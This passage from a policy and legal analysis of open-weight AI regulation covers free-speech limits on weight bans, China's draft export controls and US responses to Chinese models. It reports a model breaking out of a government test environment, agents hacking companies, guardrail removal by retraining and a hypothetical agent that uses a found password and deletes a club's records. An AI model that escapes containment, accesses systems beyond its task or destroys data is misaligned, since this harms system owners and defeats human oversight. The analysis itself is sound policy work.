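If weights are not speech, the government needs only a rational reason to restrict them, and it would almost certainly win. If they are speech, courts would normally apply intermediate scrutiny to a ban aimed at what the code does. The government would have to show an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and it could not restrict much more speech than necessary. A ban aimed at a message would face strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and the least restrictive means of protecting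 it.

A ban on publishing models that can break into computers without human help would probably get intermediate scrutiny. A ban on models that praise the Chinese Communist Party would get strict scrutiny and fail. A ban on models that explain how to grow a pathogen is a harder case, because the danger comes from the words the model writes. The government might still win, since in 2010 the Supreme Court applied a demanding test to a law that forbids giving training and expert advice to terrorist groups, and upheld it.

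The government's best argument is that a ban on publishing weights would leave most expression unrestricted. A laboratory could still publish papers about the model, offer hosted access and let selected researchers study the weights under supervision. It would lose only the ability to distribute copies that nobody can recall. The Fifth Circuit gave importance to similar permanence in a case about files for 3D-printing guns, without deciding whether the files were speech.

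A publisher's best argument is that a ban would not work. The government has to show that a restriction reduces the danger, which is difficult if people can download an equally capable model from a Chinese company. Since Kimi K2.7 could find the same software flaws as Fable 5, a ban on American weights with that ability would have restricted American publishers but left attackers free to use Kimi.

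A ban based only on a training compute threshold would be especially vulnerable to legal challenge, because it would also cover models with no dangerous ability. A ban limited to models that testing shows have abilities no published model yet has would be much easier to defend.

If developers needed a licence to publish, a court would probably also expect a short deadline for the decision and prompt judicial review. Because the Export Control Reform Act limits judicial review, a licensing system based on it might have the same defects that the panel found in *Bernstein*. Congress could avoid the problem by writing a separate statute that provides for judicial review.

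### What would China's draft restrict?

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. On 16 October 2026, in Announcement No. 48, the Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to it, 23 of them in AI. The Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) counts six AI technologies that the draft would ban from export and 17 that would need an export licence.

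Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) summarises the annex. The prohibited technologies include:

- AI that writes malicious code and alters it to avoid detection, if it meets certain thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems;
- models that provide a service after training on China's "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law;
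- high-performance agents for highly sensitive settings such as defence.

Companies would need a licence to export AI that helps find software vulnerabilities, if it meets certain benchmarks. They would also need one for models trained on "important data", a broader category than core data, and for some designs of AI chips and large computing clusters. The most significant item for open publication is the core technology of large models, which includes weights, source code and architecture. It is restricted if the model meets any one of three tests:

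- its training took at least 10^26 operations;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the global top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export.

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the controls apply to a model only if it was trained on important data and also meets a size or ranking test. Akin and Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat the training data as a separate ground for control. Their reading is probably right, because the two law firms go through the annex item by item.

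The compute test would not affect any current Chinese model. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, cites estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. Only four Chinese models, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max, have more than two trillion parameters. That number will grow, since Qwen's developer, Alibaba, said in September that it planned models with five to ten trillion. Developers could also design a model to stay just below the limit.

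The ranking test is the least predictable. The draft does not name a ranking body, and ChinaTalk points out that the draft would accept rankings of overall performance, specialised abilities, safety, training efficiency or even the number of requests a model receives. A small, cheap and popular model might therefore need a licence. Its status could also change after the developer signs a contract but before the developer delivers the weights.

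The draft treats agents separately from models. It would restrict technology for planning tasks, coordinating several agents, using tools and making strategic decisions. Jincheng Tongda & Neal explain that the tests concern, for example, how many steps an agent can carry out and how often it succeeds, so a product would not be restricted just because it is called an agent. Because these tests do not depend on training compute, they could cover a sophisticated harness, which the American and European compute thresholds miss.

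### Would Chinese developers still be able to publish weights?

The draft exempts technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. A developer that wants to publish a restricted model for the first time would need a licence, but the ministry says it would grant one automatically. In an explanation published by the state news agency Xinhua (2026), the ministry says the developer could in practice go ahead as soon as it had filed. Global Times, another state outlet, likewise reports in *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* that exports in this category could proceed upon registration.

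The automatic licence covers only restricted technology, so a developer could not use it to publish a tool on the prohibited list, such as AI that writes evasive malicious code. This is the closest the draft comes to forbidding publication. It is unclear whether a general-purpose model that happens to be good at hacking would count as such a tool.

News reports have described the treatment of hosted models in different ways, some of them warning broadly of limits on "overseas deployment". The ministry's explanation is more precise. It asks whether restricted technology moves from China to another country, which leads to these results for a restricted model:

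| What the Chinese developer does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface | Outside the controls |
| Supplies a lightweight version that runs on the user's device | Outside the controls |
| Publishes the weights for anyone to download | Needs a licence, which is automatic |
| Runs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | Needs a licence, which may be automatic |
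| Installs the model on a foreign company's servers | Needs an ordinary licence |

This is almost the reverse of the June order against Anthropic, which cut foreigners off from hosted models. The ministry's assurance about hosted access covers only restricted models. It does not mention models trained on core data, which the draft would bar companies from exporting.

Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute doubts that the licences will be as simple as they sound. He warns that the new requirements could delay or prevent partnerships with foreign cloud providers, and says the meaning of immediate clearance is still unclear (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). A government can also withdraw a promise of automatic approval later, when it would already have a list of every developer that had used it.

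### What already applies in China?

The licensing rules are only a draft, but a duty to register took effect on 16 October. It lasts until the revised catalogue comes into force. Before exporting any technology on the list, a company must tell the Ministry of Commerce what it is exporting, to whom and for what purpose. The duty covers exports that had begun but were not finished on that date. According to Announcement No. 48, a company must register when:

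- it transfers ownership of the technology abroad;
- it licenses technology in China for use abroad;
- a foreign party becomes the owner or controller of the technology;
- the ministry specifically tells it to.

ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with a registration duty of this kind. It links the rule on foreign owners to Manus, a Chinese agent company that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, but a Chinese security review later led to the deal being reversed. Under the new catalogue, officials could block a similar sale by refusing an export licence.

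The announcement does not specify whether publishing weights counts as licensing them for use abroad. The registration form has a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases. Developers seem to have read it that way. On 22 October a social media account of the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home (2026). Registration evidently did not delay them for long, although the only account of this comes from state media.

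The public consultation closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have announced a result by early December. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, still describes the changes as a proposal.

### Why did Alibaba keep its weights?

Some Chinese developers have become more cautious since the announcement. Ding and Anderson reported in Bloomberg in November 2026 that Alibaba had released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Tencent removed some hacking abilities from its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

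These companies had other reasons for caution. The security company CrowdStrike reported in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries. Kimi K3 had broken out of a test environment at the UK government's AI Security Institute, though it did not try to attack other companies. Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, carried out security reviews before publishing GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the draft.

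Alibaba could have expected an automatic licence if it had published the weights, so the draft alone does not explain why it withheld them. It may have worried that officials would classify the model's hacking abilities as prohibited technology. It may also have wanted customers to pay for access, which the draft's controls do not cover. If other companies do the same, the draft could reduce the supply of Chinese open weights even though the ministry says it wants to encourage open release.

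Removing hacking abilities from models is better than withholding every capable model, because people can still benefit from the models' other abilities. But Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that leaving offensive hacking material out of a model's training is cost-effective but imperfect. Someone who downloads the weights can try to train the missing abilities back in.

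### Should the United States ban Chinese open-weight models?

American officials have considered keeping Chinese models out of the country. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI laboratories to its Entity List in 2025. In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the White House could impose sanctions on Chinese laboratories that publish frontier models. The same month Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's leading model to train Kimi K3.

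A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025 would ban imports of AI technology developed in China, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. Read literally, it could make it a crime for a student to download Qwen, a Chinese model. Congress has not passed the bill.

Anthropic opposes a blanket ban, even though it competes with these laboratories. Dario Amodei wrote that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "are a public good". He would rather restrict exports of powerful chips, prevent industrial-scale distillation and require safety tests for all sufficiently powerful models, whether open or closed. Nvidia and the nearly 200 founders and companies behind the Y Combinator letter of July 2026 also opposed a blanket ban. Both Nvidia and Anthropic have a commercial interest in the matter. In Anthropic's case, restrictions on chips and distillation would slow its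 Chinese rivals.

Amodei's test for dangerous abilities is easier to justify than a test based on nationality. A Chinese model that cannot help anyone build a weapon is no more dangerous than an American one with the same abilities. Nationality would matter if a developer hid instructions in the weights, such as an instruction to write insecure code for certain users. This risk justifies keeping an untested Chinese model out of a power station, but it hardly justifies forbidding a student to study it.

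The legal routes to a ban all have problems. The Entity List, for example, mainly restricts what Americans may send to a listed company. Downloading a file the company has already published sends it nothing of value, although paying it for support or giving it technical help might break the rules. SiliconANGLE describes a listing as an effective ban on using the company's models without a licence, but this seems too broad for free downloads.

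If the government used sanctions to block publication, it would have to contend with the Berman Amendment's exception for informational materials. Published weights already exist, so their publisher could rely on the exception more easily than Legion LegalTech could for answers that Fable 5 had not yet written. The government would argue that weights are software rather than books or films.

In 2024 the Commerce Department used the 2019 order on technology supply chains to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States or updating copies already in use. The ban is a useful precedent for the government, but Kaspersky's program kept a connection to the company and had deep access to customers' computers. Downloaded weights need no connection to their developer, so the department would have to identify a different danger. The Berman Amendment could also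 be an obstacle.

Chinese companies in China have no First Amendment rights, but Americans who want their models do. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office delivered foreign communist propaganda only to people who asked for it. In 2025, however, the court upheld a law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell or close its American business, accepting the government's concern about TikTok's collection of users' data. A model running on an American's own computer need not send any data to China, so the government could not simply repeat that argument.

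No general federal ban on Chinese open weights had been reported by early December 2026. Governments have adopted much narrower measures. Texas and New York, for example, barred DeepSeek from state government devices in early 2025, but did not stop anyone else from downloading its models.

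## What can still be restricted after weights have been published?

After model weights have been published, governments can still restrict the companies that host and run copies, the public bodies that buy services built on them, and exports of the chips that the largest models need. Nobody can recall the copies that people have already downloaded. The restrictions work best against large models and law-abiding businesses, and they barely affect someone who runs a small model at home.

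### Why can't anyone recall a published model?

Weights are ordinary files that can be shared despite their size. Over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, a 500-gigabyte model takes about 67 minutes to download and a 14-gigabyte model about two minutes.

People can also share the files without a website. In a peer-to-peer network such as BitTorrent, everyone who downloads a file sends pieces of it to others, so there is no central server for a court to shut down. The French company Mistral has published its own models this way, by posting a link on social media.

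Attempts to withdraw a model have a poor record. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a model it offered only to approved researchers. About a week later, someone shared the weights on BitTorrent. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but converted versions were still on Hugging Face more than two years later. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published WizardLM-2 and withdrew it within about a day because they had forgotten to test it for toxic output. Others had already copied the weights and soon uploaded them again, which Microsoft's licence allowed. A year later, companies were still selling hosted access to the larger version.

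Code is no easier to withdraw than weights. In June 2019 the creator of DeepNude, a program that made fake nude pictures of women, took it offline within days of the first press coverage. The security company Sensity reported in October 2020 that people had used a bot on the messaging service Telegram, apparently built on a copy of DeepNude, to target more than 100,000 women.

Modified versions are even harder to find. A website can recognise an exact copy by its hash, a short code calculated from the file. Compressing or slightly retraining the weights changes the hash, but the model behaves almost the same. A huge number of such versions exist. Alibaba's Qwen models alone are the base of roughly 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Companies also mix these models with their own data until it is hard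 to tell where the Chinese model ends and a new American one begins, according to Tom's Hardware.

US officials have acknowledged that they cannot realistically remove models that companies already run on their own servers, according to Open Source For You.

### How much hardware does a copy need?

A copy of a model's weights is useless without enough memory to run it. Developers usually publish weights as 16-bit numbers, and users often compress them to four bits, or half a byte, which lowers quality somewhat. At four bits, the memory needed for the weights in gigabytes is half the number of parameters in billions.

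| Parameters | Memory for the weights at four bits | Hardware that can hold them |
|---|---|---|
| 27 billion | About 14 GB | A gaming graphics card with 16 or 24 GB |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips (640 GB) |
| 2.8 trillion, as in Kimi K3 | 1,400 GB | Three such servers |

The eight-chip servers used to run a trillion-parameter model cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and usually stand in data centres, so a government has some chance of controlling who gets them. Controls on these servers would not restrict the use of a 27-billion-parameter model, because it can run on a gaming card, and shops sell those by the million.

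The dividing line is less sharp in practice because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 had a trillion parameters but used about 32 billion at a time, which take up 16 gigabytes at four bits each. A workstation with enough ordinary memory to hold the whole model, and able to read 200 gigabytes per second from it, could generate at most about 12 tokens a second. That might be enough for one slow agent, but about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. A restriction on large servers limits how many agents somebody can run on a big model more than whether they can run one at all.

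### The remaining points of control

| Point of control | Main legal basis | Who escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Model-hosting sites | EU Digital Services Act; US copyright notices and sanctions | People who already have the files, peer-to-peer users and sites abroad |
| Cloud providers | The Commerce Department's supply-chain powers, not yet used for this | Customers of foreign clouds and anyone with suitable hardware |
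| Business users | The same powers, or sanctions | Companies that hide what they run, and private individuals |
| Public bodies and their contractors | Procurement laws and bans on government devices | Everyone who does not work for the government |
| Exporters of chips and services | Export Administration Regulations | Domestic users, users of small models and buyers of Chinese chips |

### Can a hosting site be made to remove a model?

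Anyone can report illegal content to a hosting site under Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services. If the report makes the illegality obvious and the site does not act promptly, the site can lose its protection from liability. A site that removes a file must tell the uploader why. Courts and national authorities can also send removal orders.

The Digital Services Act does not make dangerous weights illegal, so whoever complains to a site must identify another law that the weights break, such as copyright law. A withdrawal request under Article 93 of the AI Act would not automatically be enough, because it is addressed to the developer and the copy on the site may belong to a hobbyist. A government also cannot make a site search all its files for further copies, because Article 8 of the Digital Services Act forbids general monitoring duties. A site may still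 remove the files voluntarily under its own terms.

American copyright law has a similar notice procedure, but only the copyright owner can use it, and copyright may not protect weights at all. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggests that a company whose technology a Chinese laboratory has stolen could go to the International Trade Commission, which can exclude infringing goods from the United States. But the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit held in 2015 that the commission's power covers physical articles, not data sent over the internet, so the commission could not stop people from downloading the weights.

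Sanctions can make a site act much faster. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that ran as software on a public blockchain and hid the origin of cryptocurrency. GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, removed the project. Within weeks Matthew Green, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, had put a copy back on GitHub for teaching, and the Treasury confirmed that the sanctions did not forbid publishing the code. The software kept running throughout, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court held that the Treasury could not block the parts that nobody owned or could change. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

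Sanctions against Moonshot would have a stronger basis in one respect, because the company still licenses its model. According to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a company that sells access to AI models and has more than $20 million in annual revenue needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using Kimi K3 commercially. If the Treasury forbade dealings with Moonshot, a large American host could not lawfully sign that agreement, though someone running the model at home would not need one.

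### Would a ban on hosting and business use work?

The Trump administration considered restricting hosts in 2025. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources, describes a possible executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach. The Commerce Department also circulated draft supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open models. Officials who feared that regulation would hold back innovation stopped both plans. Some of those officials have since left, and the release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 revived the idea.

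*Test, Standardize, Restrict* explains how such rules could work. The Commerce Department could use its powers over information and communications technology under the 2019 order to bar American companies from hosting Chinese models or sending requests to servers in China. It could name individual developers, as it did with Kaspersky, or define a whole category of technology, as it did in January 2025 for internet-connected cars from China and Russia. Neither approach would require anyone to find and delete copies. The article argues for the second, with a category based on published test results and limits on particular models and uses.

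MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, makes the strongest case that this would be enough. He proposes outlawing any open model that fails a safety assessment, whatever country it comes from. The AI reporter Tony Peng objects that a ban would stop only legitimate companies, since bad actors abroad would still download the weights. MacCarthy replies that countries ban guns and child pornography even though criminals disobey, and that people still need somewhere to get a model and somewhere to run it, and American law can reach Hugging Face, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A ban would push the model into illicit channels, where ordinary companies would not use it.

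He is probably right about ordinary companies. Most businesses rent models rather than run them. The Manhattan Institute names a few of the hosts that compete to offer Chinese models, including Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks. A company with customers, auditors and a legal department has much to lose from using a forbidden model. If the mail-order firm's debt-collection agent used a Chinese model rented from Amazon, Amazon would withdraw it and the firm would pick another, without an inspector having to visit.

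MacCarthy's answer works less well against criminals. Running hundreds of agents on a trillion-parameter model takes large servers, which an American cloud company could refuse to provide, but only if it knew what the customer was running. A 27-billion-parameter model needs only one download, perhaps from a friend, and a gaming graphics card. MacCarthy concedes that foreign data centres are out of reach and looks to cooperation with China for a solution.

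Tom's Hardware notes that companies could also try to evade a ban by running the model in a data centre with no outside connection or hosting it through a foreign subsidiary, though the subsidiary might face identity checks at cloud providers and American export rules that apply abroad. The Atlantic Council raises two cases that any ban would have to settle: a Chinese model that an American start-up has improved, and a derivative hosted in Europe.

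A ban on all Chinese models would be expensive because so many people use them. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that Chinese open-weight models had about 61% of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, up from below 2% in late 2024. OpenRouter's customers like to compare models, so the share among all businesses is probably lower. MacCarthy's version, which covers only models that fail a test, would cost much less and could more credibly be called a safety measure.

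It is unclear whether hosts could apply such a test. According to *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, Microsoft is the only major provider to have publicly claimed to test a Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1. Its documentation now makes customers responsible for evaluating open-weight models that Microsoft does not sell directly.

### Restricting what governments buy

A government can refuse to buy a product without banning it for anyone else, which avoids most of the legal difficulties. The US defence act for fiscal year 2026, signed in December 2025, requires the Defense Department to exclude AI developed by DeepSeek or its parent company, High-Flyer, from its systems. It also restricts contractors' use of that AI in defence work. These rules depend on who developed the model, so they still apply when a downloaded copy runs on an American server.

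Procurement rules can spread well beyond the government, and other bodies can write NIST's voluntary guidelines into contracts. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* cites NIST's guidance on protecting sensitive but unclassified information, which defence contracts now require. It proposes the same path for AI. NIST would set measurable limits on weaknesses such as hidden backdoors and hijacking by malicious text, cloud providers would adopt them to reassure customers, and federal buyers would follow. The article estimates that regular government testing would cost $60 million a year.

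One of Axios' sources called informal pressure "slower and more durable" than a ban. The State Department warned American companies about Chinese models on 8 July 2026, according to Open Source For You, and congressional committees have investigated Airbnb and the coding service Cursor for using them. Executives may drop a model to avoid that attention. But they have no test to pass and no decision to appeal, and informal pressure doesn't affect people who never deal with the government.

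Contractors may not know where a model has been used. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* says the coding services Cursor and Windsurf have integrated models from the Chinese company Zhipu. Code that one of those models writes for a start-up today could be part of a defence system in two years.

### Where can export controls still work?

Khawam argues that export controls can still help at the right chokepoints, such as the supply of computing power and services that help users customise a model, according to the summary of his article in Dog Shirt Daily's *Off to Cause a Kerfuffle*. Controls on the weights themselves face legal and practical obstacles. He expects open-weight models to remain widely available whatever the United States does, and he urges the government to work out the limits of its existing powers before the next crisis forces it to improvise.

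Suppose a contractor for Chinese military intelligence downloads Kimi K3 and wants to turn it into a better hacking agent. American export rules don't cover the download, but if the contractor orders advanced Nvidia chips, the seller needs a licence. American engineers hired to retrain the model need one too, because the rules restrict Americans' support for foreign military-intelligence users even when nothing is exported. In May 2025 BIS warned cloud companies that the same rules may cover renting out advanced chips to train a model, if they know the model is for such a user.

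The knowledge requirement is the main gap, since the contractor is unlikely to disclose its client. As American Action Forum has pointed out, BIS also has no clear general power over cloud access to chips. It will not get one unless Congress passes the Remote Access Security Act. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed requiring cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities, but it left office without finishing the rule.

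Customisation is harder to restrict than computing power. AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* says that users can adapt a model to a specialised task in hours on a single high-end chip. Users who can do this do not need to hire anyone to do it for them. Khawam's argument is therefore most convincing for the largest models, which take many chips to retrain and many more to run at scale.

Sources disagree about whether chip controls have worked at all. The House Select Committee on the CCP maintains that China still cannot make enough advanced chips and therefore depends on foreign cloud computing, but that gaps in policy and enforcement have kept Washington from fully using this advantage. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that three years of tightening controls coincided with a shrinking gap between Chinese and American models, and pushed Chinese companies to build cheaper systems and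 give them away. According to AI Central, Zhipu trained GLM-5, an open model with 744 billion parameters, entirely on Huawei chips.

Nobody knows how quickly China would have caught up without chip controls, so the shrinking gap does not prove that they failed. Kratsios has said that Moonshot obtained advanced chips directly and through data centres in Thailand. If so, better enforcement might have slowed it. But chip controls mainly affect the development of future models. They can make Kimi K3 more expensive to run in China, but they do not affect copies on servers already there or in countries that can buy chips freely.

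### How much time could these controls buy?

If a developer keeps a dangerous model closed, people can use the delay before an open model catches up to repair the weaknesses it would exploit. Estimates of the delay vary with the measure:

| Who made the estimate | Date | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | About three months on average |
| UK AI Security Institute | December 2025 | Four to eight months |
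| CAISI, on DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About eight months |
| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Comparable to a US model released about six months earlier |

The two CAISI figures come from the National Law Review. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* also puts the lag at about six months and says it has been stable for several years. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, puts the performance gap at about 15%, which is harder to convert into a time lag.

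Fable 5 was released on 9 June 2026. With a lag of six to eight months, an equally capable open model should appear between December 2026 and February 2027. Open models may catch up sooner on some tasks. Five weeks after Fable 5's release, Kimi K3 ranked first on a major coding leaderboard, ahead of Fable 5, and Moonshot published its weights on 27 July. One leaderboard is weak evidence of equal general ability, and still weaker evidence of equal hacking ability, which also requires planning and persistence. But hacking relies heavily on coding skill, so the lag for hacking may be shorter than six months.

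Controls on large servers could add some time before the same ability reaches home computers. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models able to run on one top gaming card matched the best models of six to 12 months earlier. By that estimate, an ability that first appeared in Fable 5 could be available on a gaming card by June 2027. These averages come from general tests, and small models may do relatively worse at long tasks, which matter most for agents.

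Stopping distillation might lengthen the lag. But *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert doubts Kratsios's accusation against Moonshot, because Fable 5 probably came out too late to have much effect on Kimi K3. It also reports that Moonshot denies distilling any other model. If Lambert is right, blocking distillation would not have delayed Kimi K3 much.

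Half a year helps only those who can act in that time. A browser maker can fix a flaw and update most users in days, but a hospital may run the same equipment for a decade. The executive order of 2 June 2026 directed agencies to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) interprets this as preparation for the spread of abilities like those of Anthropic's Mythos.

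### Do safeguards in open weights survive?

A determined user can remove most current safeguards. Che and colleagues reported in early 2025 that with 16 or fewer steps of retraining, they could undo the leading methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. Some Chinese models can be misused with hardly any modification. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports that CAISI found one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, whereas comparable American models refused nearly all of them.

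MacCarthy describes a demonstration by Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who asked a Chinese open model with its guardrails removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic. The model produced an answer instead of a refusal, though not necessarily a working recipe.

MacCarthy does not think this makes safeguards pointless, because retraining can weaken the safeguards in closed models too. The comparison is only partly fair, because a company that offers retraining on its own servers can inspect the customer's data and test the retrained model.

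Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data works better than adding safeguards after training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on data from which they had filtered text about biological threats. In August 2025 they reported that the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times better than earlier post-training methods, with no loss of unrelated abilities. That same month, before releasing the weights of its open model gpt-oss, OpenAI tested the model by deliberately retraining it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The retrained model was still less capable than o3, the company's closed model at the time.

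Filtering dangerous information out of training data is less effective when the model runs as an agent. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use such information when it appeared in the prompt, and an agent's search tool can put it there.

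## What does the law require of an individual who runs an agent?

Someone who runs an AI agent at home for a personal project has almost no duties under the laws written for AI, but general law still applies. If the agent breaks into a computer, prosecutors usually have to show that its operator intended the break-in or knew about it. The victim, however, can sue for negligence, which requires only carelessness.

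For example, a hobbyist in California asks an agent to collect old bird records from the web overnight. The agent runs in OpenClaw on her home computer, using an open-weight model. At 2 am it finds a password in a public file and uses it to log in to a birdwatching club's server. The agent reorganises the club's database to speed up its search and deletes ten years of members' records in the process. The club pays $8,000 for repairs.

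### What would the police have to prove?

The required state of mind varies between offences. The table covers the most relevant ones in the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), available on the government site GovInfo, and the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990.

| Offence | What the operator must have intended or known |
|---|---|
| US, (a)(2): obtaining information | Intended to access the computer without authorisation |
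| US, (a)(5)(A): damage by sending code or commands | Knowingly sent them and intended the damage |
| US, (a)(5)(B): reckless damage | Intended the unauthorised access and was reckless about damage |
| US, (a)(5)(C): damage and loss | Intended the unauthorised access; the damage can be accidental |
| UK, section 1: unauthorised access | Intended to get access to a program or data and knew it was unauthorised |
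| UK, section 3: impairing a computer | Knew the act was unauthorised, and intended to impair the computer or was reckless about it |

The hobbyist has probably committed none of these offences. Section 1 of the British act applies only if she knew, when she caused her computer to act, that the access was unauthorised. She started the agent deliberately on the evening before the break-in, but she did not know then that the club's server existed.

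That could be different if she had told the agent to take records from any server with a weak password, because she would then have intended unauthorised access. The agent's choice of server would not matter, because section 1 does not require her to have a particular computer in mind.

*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) suggests that prosecutors could use the American offence of reckless damage against a company that disables a model's safeguards and leaves it a route to the internet. Recklessness is enough for the damage, but the prosecutor would still have to prove that somebody intended the access, which is hard when an agent has broken in on its own.

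They also cite the case of Robert Morris, a student whose self-copying program crashed computers across the early internet in 1988. A court upheld his conviction even though he had not meant to cause damage. However, Morris had designed his program to enter other people's computers, while the hobbyist only asked for bird records.

In August 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held in *Amazon v. Perplexity* that an AI shopping assistant was "a tool, not a person", and that the user was the one who accessed Amazon's computers. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) warned readers in its headline that they might violate hacking law even though their agent can't. The court's reasoning could help a prosecutor show that the hobbyist herself accessed the club's server. It would not show that she did so intentionally, because Perplexity's users had asked the assistant to shop on Amazon, whereas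 she had never mentioned the club.

Justice Department policy also requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised (Johnson 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). Leonard Bailey, who once led the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge for the recent intrusions by AI companies' agents. The executive order of 2 June directs the attorney general to prioritise action against people who use AI to break into computers illegally, but it cannot change what the statute requires.

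The police may be able to stop the agent even if nobody can be convicted. The break-in looks like ordinary hacking to the club. If investigators trace it to the hobbyist's address, a judge can issue a search warrant on probable cause that the house contains evidence of a crime, without deciding whether the hobbyist is guilty. Seizing the computer would stop the agent, and investigators might then use its logs to clear her. The police might not prioritize an $8,000 loss, though. FBI Director Kash Patel told Congress in September that the bureau should pursue people who create rogue models to commit crimes, according to the Los Angeles Times article *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026).

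### When does a warning change the answer?

Suppose the club traces the connection and emails the hobbyist to say that her computer is logged in to its server and deleting files. She reads the message but leaves the agent running. She now knows that the access is continuing and that the club objects, and she could end it by closing a program. If she restarts the agent the next evening with the same task and saved password, a prosecutor would have a fairly strong case that she intentionally accessed the server.

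Under English criminal law, someone who creates a danger by accident has to take reasonable steps against it after noticing it. The House of Lords applied this rule in 1983 when it upheld the arson conviction of a man who had fallen asleep with a lit cigarette, woken to find his mattress smouldering and moved to another room. Her lawyer could argue that leaving a program running is not an act, and that criminal law mostly punishes acts, but a British prosecutor could respond by applying the same rule to an agent.

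Ignoring the warning would not necessarily protect her. American courts treat wilful blindness as knowledge, and a 2011 Supreme Court decision defined it as believing that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoiding confirming it. Switching off the agent's logs after the club's email might qualify, but being too lazy to read them would not.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that after a second, third or fourth agentic hack, an AI company can no longer claim that it did not know what its agents could do. This is a persuasive argument that the next hack is foreseeable. It is weaker on intent, because a company can know that an agent might break in somewhere without intending it to. It is weaker still against a hobbyist who has read the news but never seen a laboratory's test results.

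Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026 to close this gap. It would apply parts of the CFAA to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. It would also make developers liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and they did not add reasonable safeguards. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the liability would be criminal and civil.

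That summary leaves it unclear whose recklessness counts, since an agent has no state of mind that a jury could judge. If the operator must be reckless, the hobbyist would risk prosecution after the club's email but probably not before it. If she only has to know that she is running an agent, almost every user whose agent misbehaves could face prosecution. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes Hawley as writing that the bill would make users liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way", which supports the narrower reading. The bill was still a proposal on 9 November, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), and it too will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

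### What would the club have to prove?

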